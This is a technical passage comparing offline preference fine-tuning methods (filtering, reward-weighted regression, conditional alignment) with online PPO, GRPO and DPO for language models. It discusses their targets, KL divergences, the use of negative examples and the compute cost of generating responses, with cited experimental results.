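FA, RWR and PPO all start from the reference model and shift probability towards responses with high rewards. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, say that methods of this kind have the same optimal policy in theory, but that finding it would take full coverage and infinite computation. If all three methods did reach the same distribution, π_opt, offline training would be enough, and a developer could choose the method that takes the least compute.

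The argument assumes that the methods share a target, that the dataset contains the good responses, that training fits the target exactly, and that one weight per response is enough.

### The three updates in one form

Each method changes the policy's parameters in the direction

E[ c · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where c is a coefficient that depends on the method. A positive coefficient makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The table gives the coefficients in the four-response example for a first update on responses from the reference model.

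| Method | Coefficient c | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA, t = 0 | 1 if r > t, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RWR, β = 1 | exp(r/β) | 0.37 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 54.6 |
| PPO | Ratio times advantage, or 0 where the clip removes the gradient | −0.92 | 1.08 | 2.08 | 4.08 |

The table treats each response as a single token. In a longer response, PPO's coefficient can differ from token to token, while FA and RWR each use one coefficient for the whole response.

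Only PPO has a negative coefficient, but with a large enough sample, RWR also lowers the probability of A at this first update. This is because subtracting the same constant from every coefficient leaves the average update unchanged when the responses come from the current policy, as with PPO's baseline. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to add a baseline to another method whose weights are always positive. Subtracting the average weight of 2.25 from RWR's coefficients gives −1.88 for A and 0.47, 5.14 and 52.4 for the other responses.

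The equivalence can fail when the sample is small. If a batch contains only As, FA makes no update, RWR makes A more likely and PPO makes it less likely. The equivalence also fails once the policy has moved away from the model that generated the data. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the average of ∇ log π over off-policy responses is generally not zero, so a constant that is harmless on-policy changes what the policy learns offline.

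### Different targets

FA has a different target from the other two methods. Its exact fit at t = 0 leaves B 30 times as likely as D, but in π_opt at β = 1, B is only 1.5 times as likely as D. No other value of β gives the filter's distribution either. Removing A completely would require β to approach zero, while leaving the odds between B and D unchanged would require β to be infinite.

RWR aims at π_opt if the reference model wrote the responses. Suppose instead that people wrote them, and that they gave A 10 percent of the time, B 30, C 40 and D 20. An exact RWR fit at β = 1 would then produce D with probability 0.74, and its mean reward would be 3.42, compared with 1.83 for π_opt. But its KL divergence from the reference model would be 3.25 nats, so its value on the KL-penalised objective would be 0.17, compared with 0.81 for π_opt. This may be the better model if the human answers are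 good, but it is different from the one that PPO aims at.

A developer could correct for the source of the data by multiplying each weight by π_ref(y | x)/μ(y | x), but for human text nobody knows μ. Richemond and colleagues avoid the problem with a different offline loss:

loss = ½ · E_μ[ ( r(x, y) − V(x) − β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) )² ]

V(x) is a second learned function. The loss is zero when the reward minus the KL penalty is the same for every response to a prompt, as it is at π_opt. Richemond and colleagues prove that π_opt is the only solution, however often each response appears in the data, as long as the data source and the reference model can produce the same set of responses. In the form used above, the coefficient is proportional to r − V − β · log(π/π_ref), which is PPO's penalised reward minus a baseline, computed on stored responses, and it can be negative. RWR's dependence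 on the data source therefore comes from its loss, and offline training does not require it.

### Responses missing from the data

A correct target does not help if the dataset lacks the responses that have high probability under that target. In 50 draws from the reference model, the probability of getting no D is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61. If D is missing and the other responses appear in their usual proportions, an exact RWR fit gives A a probability of 0.13, B 0.48 and C 0.39. Its mean reward is 1.13 instead of 1.83. Reducing the chance of missing D to below 5 percent takes about 300 draws. It would take about 3 million if D had a probability of one in a million.

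A language model can partly make up for such gaps because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose D scores well because it includes a check of its calculation. If the data for other prompts contain high-scoring responses with similar checks, training on them may make D more likely for this prompt too. But the model can't learn a behavior this way if it is missing from the whole dataset.

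Sampling again from the updated policy gives a rare response another chance to appear, possibly a better one. Suppose a first round of training cuts A from 60 to 10 percent and the other responses grow in proportion. D then rises from 1 to 2.25 percent, even if the policy never trained on it, and the probability that 50 new responses include at least one D rises from 0.39 to 0.68. If the policy exactly fit data without D, D's probability would be zero and further sampling could not produce it. Finding D by repeated sampling therefore depends on the imperfect fit of real training, or on a KL penalty that keeps the probabilities of responses from falling to zero too early.

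### Forward and reverse KL

RWR and PPO measure the distance to π_opt differently. RWR on the reference model's responses minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(π_opt ‖ π), while PPO minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_opt). Both divergences are zero when π equals π_opt, so the choice would not matter if training reached that target.

The forward KL averages over the target's responses, so it is large when the policy rarely gives a response that the target often gives. To keep it small, an imperfect policy has to spread its probability over all the good responses. The reverse KL averages over the policy's responses, so it is large when the policy often gives responses that the target avoids. Leaving out a good response increases it comparatively little.

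Suppose a question has two equally good answers, "yes" with a reason for yes and "no" with a reason for no. The target gives each with probability 0.49 and each of the two mismatched combinations with probability 0.01. Now take a policy that can only choose the verdict and the reason independently. Minimizing the forward KL makes it choose each at random with equal probability, so half its answers contradict themselves. If it minimizes the reverse KL instead, it gives one of the good answers about 95 percent of the time, a mismatched answer about 5 percent of the time, and the other good answer almost never.

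A transformer can match a reason to a verdict, but Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, found a similar pattern in real language models. They trained GPT-2 towards the same targets with four divergences, always sampling from the current policy, so that only the divergence changed. In one experiment, which used a sentiment classifier for the reward, training with the reverse KL gave by far the highest reward but less varied text. Across their tasks, the reverse KL generally gave high reward and low diversity, and the forward KL gave the opposite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure, fell between them. The differences persisted up to 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size they tried.

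Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 to include a particular word, such as "Wikileaks", which the original model used in only 8 of every million texts. Training with the other divergences brought the model closer to the target, as measured by forward KL, than training with the forward KL did. They suspect that the forward KL's very uneven coefficients made training noisy. Those coefficients were π_opt/π because they sampled from the current policy. RWR on stored responses uses exp(r/β) instead, so the result applies to RWR only in part. Training with the forward KL still did worse when the policy had enough capacity to represent the target exactly. With the reverse KL, the policy lost variety early on but later recovered it.

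The two divergences also lead training along different paths when the target is within reach. Tajwar and colleagues derive the gradient step for a simple model that has one adjustable score per response and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. A forward-KL step changes each score in proportion to the target probability minus the current one. A reverse-KL step changes it in proportion to the current probability times the advantage after the KL penalty. For the four-response example at β = 1, the first steps are:

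| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.50 | +0.06 | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Reverse KL | −0.55 | +0.32 | +0.19 | +0.04 |

The forward KL raises the probability of D most, and the reverse KL raises that of B most. So exact weighted regression has an advantage when the best response is rare but in the dataset. PPO first raises the probability of good responses that the policy already gives often, and may converge on them before it finds a better one.

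The source of the data also matters. If RWR draws new responses for every update, its average update becomes a policy gradient with exp(r/β) as the reward. Tajwar and colleagues classify this online version, like PPO, as a regularised form of reverse KL, and the offline version as forward KL.

### One weight for the whole response

In the four-token example from the section on PPO, the second token introduced an error and the complete response scored 0.5. At β = 1, RWR multiplies the loss of all four tokens by exp(0.5) = 1.65, so the update on this response reinforces the error along with the other three tokens. PPO with λ = 0.95 gives the error an advantage of −0.72 and the next token an advantage of +0.29.

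With unlimited data, one weight per response would be enough, because the noise would average out, as it does for PPO with λ = 1. In an exact RWR fit, a token's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by the average weight of all the responses that continue from it, then rescaled. An error lowers that average, so the token containing it loses probability. A finite dataset may contain only one response with a given opening, so the noise in that response's weight can't average out.

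*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) suggests how much sound reasoning a single right-or-wrong verdict on a response can hide. It describes fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on either 19,000 reasoning responses with correct final answers or 19,000 with wrong answers to the same prompts. The model trained on wrong answers did only 5 to 10 percent worse across benchmarks, and it beat the standard instruction-tuned model by 31.67 percent on the 2024 AIME. The wrong responses contained many sound steps, including attempts to check the work and try another approach, but a filter on the final answer would have discarded them all. However, the responses came from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, so a model's own wrong answers may be less useful.

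PPO's token-level advantages may not solve the problem in practice, because they depend on the critic's accuracy. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with PPO and with GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage. PPO solved 76.6 percent of the MATH test problems on the first attempt, and GRPO solved 76.3 percent. On the harder 2025 AIME, GRPO scored 10.3 percent and PPO scored 8.5 percent.

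### Lowering the probability of bad responses

FA and RWR can make bad responses less likely only by making good ones more likely. This does not always work, because good and bad responses to a prompt often share much of their wording. When Tajwar and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and Mistral 7B on only the preferred response from each pair, the rejected responses became more likely too.

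Their cleanest test of a negative signal used an artificial task in which each response was a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the reward was known exactly. They ran best-of-n selection offline, then added a term that lowers the probability of the rejected responses. The added term raised the reward significantly, whether the best responses were common or rare under the reference model. It also moved the policy further from where it started.

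Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO, which lowers the probability of rejected responses, with two supervised methods, offline RWR and fine-tuning on preferred responses. They trained language models on tasks where the reward depended on length. DPO did better than both supervised methods when the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference model rarely wrote. All three did about equally well when the reward favoured responses of typical length. DPO also differs from the supervised methods in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the results from the artificial task. But it suggests that supervised methods can be enough when the reference model already gives good responses often.

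Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B online on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight new responses per problem. One run learned only from correct responses, which makes it a form of online filtering, and another learned only from incorrect ones. In the table, pass@k is the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
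|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct ones at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on incorrect responses produced most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy. It also preserved the variety the model needs to solve a problem within many attempts, which training on correct responses reduced. AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points at pass@256 is a single problem, but the MATH results show the same pattern.

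Zhu and colleagues explain this at the level of single tokens. Raising the probability of a sampled token lowers the probability of every alternative, including other correct ones. Lowering it makes the alternatives more likely, with the largest increases going to those that were already likely. Training on incorrect responses therefore depends on the model already having good alternatives. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tests this limit on logic tasks where the starting model was weak, and finds that training only on correct responses worked consistently better than training only on incorrect ones. On tasks where the model was strong, training on either kind was enough. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that training only on incorrect responses matched standard reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of problems.

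Carrino and colleagues tested the reverse change by setting all negative advantages in GRPO to zero. Their smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged 17.0 percent on English mathematics benchmarks, compared with 25.6 percent with full GRPO and 19.8 percent before training. For the two larger models, the change lowered the average by only 1.6 and 0.3 points. They call negative feedback essential, but their results support that only for the smallest model.

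Negative updates can also destabilise training. Zhu and colleagues saw performance fall noticeably when they trained on incorrect responses alone for hundreds of steps, but not when they also gave correct responses a small weight. The danger is greater offline because the policy keeps training on bad responses that it has already stopped writing. If the simple model with one score per response now gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.15, a small step that lowers A raises B the most, raises C slightly and makes D, the best response, less likely. On-policy training rarely takes this step because the policy rarely writes A, but training on a stored dataset that is 60 percent As would repeat it constantly.

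Tajwar and colleagues observed a related effect when they trained the Pythia model with DPO. The preferred responses became less likely along with the rejected ones, so the probability went to responses in neither group. The preferred responses became more likely with Mistral 7B, where the two responses in each training pair came from different models and were easier to tell apart.

Some negative examples are also more useful than others. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that, during a critical phase of training, each additional negative example improved accuracy about ten times as much as an additional positive one. It also reports that plausible wrong answers helped far more than obviously wrong ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. A policy's own recent mistakes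 are probably plausible too, which would make them better negative examples than arbitrary stored ones.

Most of these experiments used problems with checkable answers, where a wrong answer is wrong whatever else is in the batch. Zhu and colleagues note that learned reward models differ because developers usually compare their scores with the batch average. The same response can then receive a positive coefficient in a batch of weak responses and a negative one in a batch of strong responses, so the benefits of negative examples in mathematics may not carry over fully to training on human preferences.

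## What offline training saves, and what the saving bought

Generating new responses throughout training usually takes more compute than any other part of a PPO run. FA and RWR avoid most of this compute when they train on stored responses.

### What makes online training expensive

A model can train on a stored response of 1,000 tokens in a single forward and backward pass, because all the tokens are already there and it can process them in parallel. To write a response of that length, it has to run 1,000 times, since each token depends on the ones before it. Each run reads all the weights from memory, about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are therefore efficient only when they write many responses at once, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found in *PipelineRL* that, for a 7-billion-parameter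 model on one Nvidia H100 GPU, the number of tokens per second rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous responses, up to 128. Spreading a small batch over more GPUs therefore saves little time.

Responses also differ in length. In the mathematics data and production workload that *DORA* describes, the longest 1 percent of responses were more than ten times as long as the median. GPUs that finish early have to wait for these. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a training system designed to avoid the wait. Slides about *AReaL* illustrate the problem with a batch in which most responses take ten minutes and one takes two hours. If four GPUs write one response each and one response is long, the other three sit idle for 110 of the 120 minutes, which wastes 69 percent of the total GPU time.

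PPO's four models also wait for one another. The reward model cannot score a response until the policy finishes it, and the policy cannot update until it has the scores and the critic's predictions. Hu and colleagues gave each model its own machines: 64 GPUs for the policy, 16 for the critic, and 8 each for the reward model and the reference model. Some of these 96 GPUs were always idle while they waited for others.

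PPO's four models take up a lot of memory. A model in training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser, while a frozen model needs about 2. If each model has 8 billion parameters, the policy and critic need 128 gigabytes each and the two frozen models need 16 each, for a total of 288 gigabytes before any data. Supervised training needs only the policy's 128. To fit PPO in memory, Hu and colleagues split its models across groups of four GPUs even while the policy was generating text, which made the calculations less efficient.

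After an update, the system has to copy the new weights to the machines that write responses. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) compares 80 methods for making generation more efficient. One system it describes sends only the weights that changed, which are fewer than 2 percent in a typical step, and this makes copying about seven times as fast.

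Tuning hyperparameters multiplies all of this work. A different learning rate or KL penalty produces a different policy, which generates different responses, so developers have to generate new data for every PPO trial. With offline training, they can score a stored set of responses once and reuse it in every trial. Lu and colleagues call this "infer once, train many".

The difference can be written as two sums. The online sum follows Gholipour and colleagues' breakdown of a training step:

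online cost = N · (writing + scoring + updating + copying)

offline cost = writing the dataset + scoring the dataset + N · updating

N is the number of steps. If people or other models have already written the responses, the writing term in the offline sum is zero. But if the developer samples as many new responses as an online run would use, both methods require the same amount of writing. The offline method then saves only on copying and waiting, and on any later trial that reuses the data.

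### Hu and colleagues' comparison

Hu and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter GPT-style model and a reward model of the same size, which they trained on two public collections of human preferences, Anthropic Helpful and Open Assistant. They then trained the supervised model with FA (t = 0), RWR (β = 5), PPO and conditional alignment, using about 100,000 samples for each method.

Conditional alignment is the method that puts the score in the prompt. In training, each prompt includes the normalised score of the response that follows, and the loss is the usual supervised one:

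conditional loss = −log π(y | x, r)

The model learns to write both good and bad responses, and learns which scores go with each. After training, the user's prompt always includes a high score. The first version of the paper called the method Decision Transformer alignment, after a 2021 technique for control tasks. Hu and colleagues used a score of 5.0, though most scores in the data lay between −2.5 and 2.5. When they asked how to improve their time management, the model listed suggestions at a score of 5.0, replied with a vague question at 0, and wrote about code for differential equations at −5.0.

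In the four-response example, every response has a different score, so a model that fit the data exactly would always write D when asked for a score of 4 and A when asked for −1. Conditional alignment is like a filter that the developer sets after training instead of before. If the developer asks for a score of 5, which no response has, the result depends on how the network extrapolates.

GPT-4 rated the answers to 160 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. Hu and colleagues also ranked the answers to 100 prompts by hand, leaving out code and mathematics. The hours in the table are for a single Nvidia A100 GPU and come from the later version of the paper.

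| Model | A100 hours | GPT-4, Vicuna prompts | GPT-4, MT-Bench prompts | GPT-4, average | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | 4 |
| FA | 27.5 | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 3 |
| RWR | 64 | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 5 |
| Conditional alignment | 65 | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 1 |
| PPO | 730 | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 2 |

FA took about 4 percent of PPO's GPU time and RWR about 9 percent, but neither matched PPO's results. GPT-4 rated both below the supervised model they started from. Humans, however, ranked FA above the supervised model, and FA also came out ahead of it when Hu and colleagues converted GPT-4's ratings to ranks for each prompt. Ratings and ranks can disagree in this way if FA often wins by a small margin and sometimes loses by a large one, because a lead of 0.1 points counts as a full place in a ranking.

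Conditional alignment matched PPO with 9 percent of the GPU time. It scored 0.04 points higher, but that difference is too small to mean much. FA and RWR learned from the same stored responses but, with these settings, used them less effectively.

The temperature is a likely reason RWR gained little from the reward, because at β = 5 the weights of most responses differed by a factor of at most 2.7. This is an inference from the settings, since Hu and colleagues did not test other temperatures. The temperature would not explain why RWR fell 0.83 points below the supervised model. That may be because the dataset included responses from the reward model's training pairs, presumably some that people had rejected. Unweighted fine-tuning on the same data would have shown whether this was the cause.

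Hu and colleagues had expected FA and RWR to beat the supervised model and suggested that the two methods needed more tuning. Such tuning takes little compute offline, which is one of the main advantages of offline training. The single PPO run used 730 GPU hours, enough for eleven RWR runs, each with a different temperature.

The evaluation also had weaknesses. GPT-4 saw all five answers together, each labelled with its method. The human reviewers looked for rich content, clear presentation and a friendly tone, and did not check whether the answers were true. When asked how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute, the model trained with conditional alignment and the PPO model both gave long answers full of statistics. The first said 200 million and the second said 70 billion a day, which is about 49 million a minute, so at least one of them was badly wrong.

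Length probably affected the scores too. When asked whether job creation or technological progress was more important, the RWR model answered only "Technological progress", while the PPO model wrote several paragraphs. GPT-4 was told to ignore length but also to consider the level of detail, so its scores may partly reflect the length of the answers each method taught the model to write.

### Two versions, one set of scores

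The two versions of the paper describe different training data but report the same GPT-4 scores. In the first version, the supervised model generated 33,300 of the roughly 100,000 stored responses, and the rest came from the datasets for the supervised model and the reward model. The later version describes only existing samples. It lists 27.5, 64 and 65 hours for the three offline methods, each exactly 25 fewer than the first version's 52.5, 89 and 90. But a caption in the later version still describes the hours as including generation, so it is unclear which dataset produced the scores.

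In the first version, the supervised model wrote its responses by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, because Hu and colleagues found that this gave better answers than random sampling. They argued that out-of-distribution errors, the mistakes a policy can make when it moves away from its training data, weren't a concern because the supervised model could generate unlimited samples. But greedy decoding produces the same answer to a prompt every time, and even random sampling would rarely produce low-probability responses. The later version lists the neglect of these errors as a limitation.

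### Where PPO's 730 hours went

The 25-hour difference between the versions gives a rough estimate of generation time. If it took 25 hours to write 33,300 responses, PPO's 100,000 would take about 75. RWR's 64 hours covered scoring the dataset and training one 8-billion-parameter model on it, while PPO trained two models of that size, the policy and the critic. Doubling the 64 hours and adding 75 for generation gives about 200 hours for PPO. This estimate is probably low, because the PPO model wrote longer answers than the supervised model, but it is still far below PPO's 730 hours.

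Much of the remaining time probably went to waiting and to splitting models across GPUs. Hu and colleagues say their PPO system was at an early stage and they had not tried generating responses asynchronously. So a large part of the elevenfold difference between PPO and RWR reflects the state of one PPO system in 2023 rather than what online learning requires in general.

Offline training can also take many GPU hours if it needs many new responses. Suppose a developer wants eight responses to each of the 100,000 prompts, to choose the best or weight them against one another. At the same rate of 25 GPU hours per 33,300 responses, generating these 800,000 would take about 600 GPU hours, close to PPO's total. This is again an inference, and it assumes responses of the same length. FA could finish in 27.5 hours only because nearly all the text already existed. A developer who wants better coverage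 has to spend GPU time generating the extra samples, though later runs can reuse them.

### How much time generation takes now

Since 2023, developers have turned to training models that reason at length before they answer, which makes generation a larger share of training time. In a synchronous system, the policy finishes a batch of responses before it trains on them. Gholipour and colleagues found that generation in such a system took 49 percent of an average step with fairly short responses and 58 percent with long reasoning. Earlier measurements they cite range from about 70 percent to over 90 percent. *DORA* gives 50 to 80 percent, and *ReFlow* (2026) gives around 80 percent.

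Generation can take a large share of the time even when a developer devotes more hardware to it. *PEARL* (2026) describes a run in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned to fix problems in real software. Generation took 81.8 percent of the time, although it had four times as many GPUs as training. In this kind of task, the model has to wait for the result of each action before continuing, which happens several times per response.

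The share of training time spent on generation limits how much offline training can save. If generation takes half the time, eliminating it makes training twice as fast. If it takes 80 percent, training becomes five times as fast, and at 90 percent, ten times. Offline training gets close to these limits only if the responses already exist. It also saves some time on scoring and copying.

### Writing and training at the same time

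Asynchronous systems keep the data online and reduce waiting by generating responses and training in parallel. Long responses are difficult to handle when they are still unfinished as the new weights arrive.

Fu and colleagues' system pauses the response, loads the new weights and resumes. PipelineRL does the same after every update. Models keep the intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them, and PipelineRL reuses these even though they come from the old weights. Piché and colleagues found that the resulting responses were only slightly further from the current policy's distribution than those produced by recomputing the results. *DORA* keeps several versions of the policy side by side. Each response finishes under the version that started it, and new responses start under the latest one.

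Piché and colleagues express the trade-off as a product:

learning speed = reward gained per response × responses processed per second

A synchronous system can process more responses per second by generating a large batch and making many updates on it, but the responses become more out of date with each update and improve the policy less. When Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, their conventional version worked with up to 32 updates per batch, but training diverged with 64.

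On 128 H100 GPUs, PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as the conventional system with 32 updates per batch. Some of PipelineRL's tokens were very old when the policy trained on them. Even so, its effective sample size, which Piché and colleagues calculated from the ratios between new and old probabilities, was about the same as the conventional system's with 8 updates per batch. The speedup is partly an estimate, because they measured the conventional system on fewer GPUs and adjusted the result to represent 128.

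A simplified calculation in the PipelineRL paper shows where the speedup comes from. In the conventional system, all 128 GPUs generate responses and then all 128 train the model, but towards the end of each batch most GPUs have few responses left to generate. In PipelineRL, 44 GPUs that always have a full batch generate 92 percent as many tokens per second as the 128 do, and the other 84 can train the model continuously. By this calculation, PipelineRL is nearly 1.6 times as fast overall.

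| System | Reported speedup | Largest model in the comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL | 2.77 times the throughput | 32 billion parameters | Gholipour and colleagues |
| LlamaRL | 10.7 times as fast per step | 405 billion | Gholipour and colleagues |
| PipelineRL | About twice as fast to the same reward | 7 billion | Piché and colleagues |
| DORA | Up to 2.12 times the throughput | Open-source benchmarks | *DORA* |

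We can't rank the systems by these figures, because each comes from different hardware, tasks and baselines. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the gain from overlapping the two stages can never exceed the idle time it removes. LlamaRL's speedup is probably so large because a synchronous system wastes so much time with a 405-billion-parameter model. Piché and colleagues expect a smaller gain from PipelineRL when responses are all about the same length, when hardware is so scarce that every GPU is already busy, or when it is so plentiful that the longest response limits the speed.

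According to *ReFlow*, existing asynchronous systems still leave GPUs idle. *PEARL* explains that when generation is slower than training, the training GPUs have to wait after each update. Older data can also harm learning, and it is largely unknown how much delay is safe. Gholipour and colleagues note that results for most systems cover only one limit on the age of the data.

For these reasons, many developers still train synchronously. *WAR* (2026) argues that using only the latest policy's responses makes training more stable and results easier to debug and reproduce. In July 2026, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reported that most large-scale reinforcement learning for language models was still synchronous. Two months later, *PEARL* reported that asynchronous training was increasingly common in industry. Meituan, the company behind *DORA*,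 trained a model with about 500 billion parameters asynchronously on thousands of processors, and reports that generation ran up to 6.2 times as fast as before.

### Writing fewer tokens

Online training can also take less compute if the policy generates less text, and Gholipour and colleagues describe several ways to do this. DeepScaleR limited responses to 8,000 tokens early in training, then raised the limit to 16,000 and finally 24,000. The run took about 3,800 A100 hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 if it had used the full length from the start. GRESO uses past rewards to skip prompts on which all of the policy's responses will probably get the same score, since GRPO learns nothing from them. It needed less than a third as many responses and halved the training time.

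ESPO stops a response partway through if it seems likely to fail. This cut the number of tokens by more than 20 percent, and the trained model solved 46.3 percent of the 2024 AIME problems. Stopping the same share of responses at random gave 42.4 percent, so the choice of which responses to stop mattered. ESPO also stopped a few responses (2.7 percent) that would have succeeded.

Such results are hard to combine into one estimate of how much more efficient online training has become. A faster step does not help if training then needs more steps, and a method that needs fewer responses may take longer to generate each one. Only 12 of the 80 methods in the survey have reported improvements in both system speed and the amount learned from each response. Gholipour and colleagues recommend comparing the total resources needed to reach the same quality.

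### The case for offline training in 2026

Lu and colleagues presented PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 in January 2026 as evidence that offline reinforcement learning remains a strong alternative to online methods such as GRPO. They argue that a fixed dataset makes training more stable, because an error in the policy can't corrupt the data for the next update. The machines that generate responses can also run at full speed without waiting for new weights, and developers can optimise generation and training separately. But they accept that the best answers in the dataset limit what the model can learn, so they recommend offline training for models that are already strong.

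Their starting model was one of these. It had 32 billion parameters, and they had fine-tuned it on 666,000 mathematics answers from the larger DeepSeek-R1-0528. For the offline stage, they selected questions to which DeepSeek's model had given long answers. Their own model answered each question eight times, and another model checked the answers, giving correct ones a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. Lu and colleagues dropped questions whose eight answers were all correct or all wrong, along with correct answers of more than 48,000 tokens. This left 14,512 correct answers and 15,703 wrong ones.

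Because the dataset includes wrong answers, the method is neither FA nor RWR. Its loss is

loss = −Σᵢ Rᵢ · pᵢ

where Rᵢ is the reward and pᵢ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the answer's tokens. Using this mean instead of a log-probability keeps the loss bounded, since pᵢ always lies between 0 and 1. It also weakens the push against a wrong answer as pᵢ falls, which reduces the danger of training repeatedly on mistakes the policy no longer makes.

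Accuracy rose from 85.7 to 90.9 percent on the 2024 AIME and from 84.2 to 85.6 percent on the 2025 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gains are about 1.6 and 0.4 problems. The improvement came mainly on answers longer than 32,000 tokens. The model also wrote longer answers after this training, so some of the computation moved from training to use.

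The experiment shows that offline training can improve an already strong model, but not that online training would have done worse or taken longer. Lu and colleagues did not run GRPO from the same starting point, and they report no training hours. Even before the offline stage, their model scored higher than Skywork-OR1-32B, a model trained online that scored 82.2 and 73.3 percent in their table, so comparing the two models is little help in judging offline against online training.

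### How far the gap has narrowed

If an asynchronous system made Hu and colleagues' PPO run 2.77 times as fast, as AReaL did for other tasks, it would take about 264 GPU hours instead of 730. That is still about four times the 65 hours that conditional alignment took. By the earlier estimate, removing all the waste would leave about 200 hours, or three times as many as conditional alignment. So for short answers and an existing dataset, PPO may now take three or four times as many GPU hours as conditional alignment, down from about eleven. No one has measured this directly, and a speedup on one cluster may not carry over to another.

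For long reasoning, how much offline training saves depends more on who writes the responses. If another model has already written good ones, offline training skips generation, the step that takes the most compute in an online run. If the developer has to generate them, the saving comes mostly from using each response several times. Lu and colleagues generated 48,544 answers. An online run with the same number of updates, using each answer once, would have needed at least 102,400, about twice as many.

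Asynchronous systems do least to reduce the computation needed for tuning. Ten offline trials with Lu and colleagues' settings could share the same 48,544 answers, while ten online trials would have to generate more than a million.

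## Does sampling from the current model give a better result?

Training on stored responses saves compute, but a developer also needs to know how much worse it makes the model. Hu and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because PPO differed from offline FA and RWR in its update rule as well as its data. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the loss fixed and varying the age of the responses, or by giving every method fresh responses and varying the loss.

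### The same loss on old and new responses

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the age of the responses most directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, whose loss for a pair of responses is

DPO loss = −log σ( β · log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) )

This is the reward model's pairwise loss with β · log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. It can be computed for any pair of responses, regardless of their source. The offline run used pairs generated by the starting model before training. The other runs copied the latest weights into the model that generated the responses after every s updates, with s between 1 and 100.

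For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair contained one random correct answer and one random incorrect one. The table gives average accuracy over 50 attempts at each problem.

| Training | s | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
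| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline training improved the model about half as much as online training did. Replacing the responses every 100 updates (s = 100) was enough to close the gap. The differences among s = 100, 10 and 1 are too small to rank these settings, especially on AMC23, where the standard errors are around 5 points.

Lanchantin and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. Here a learned reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a pair. In both tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the trained model's answers with a baseline's, and AlpacaEval also adjusts for length.

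| Training | s | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
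| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

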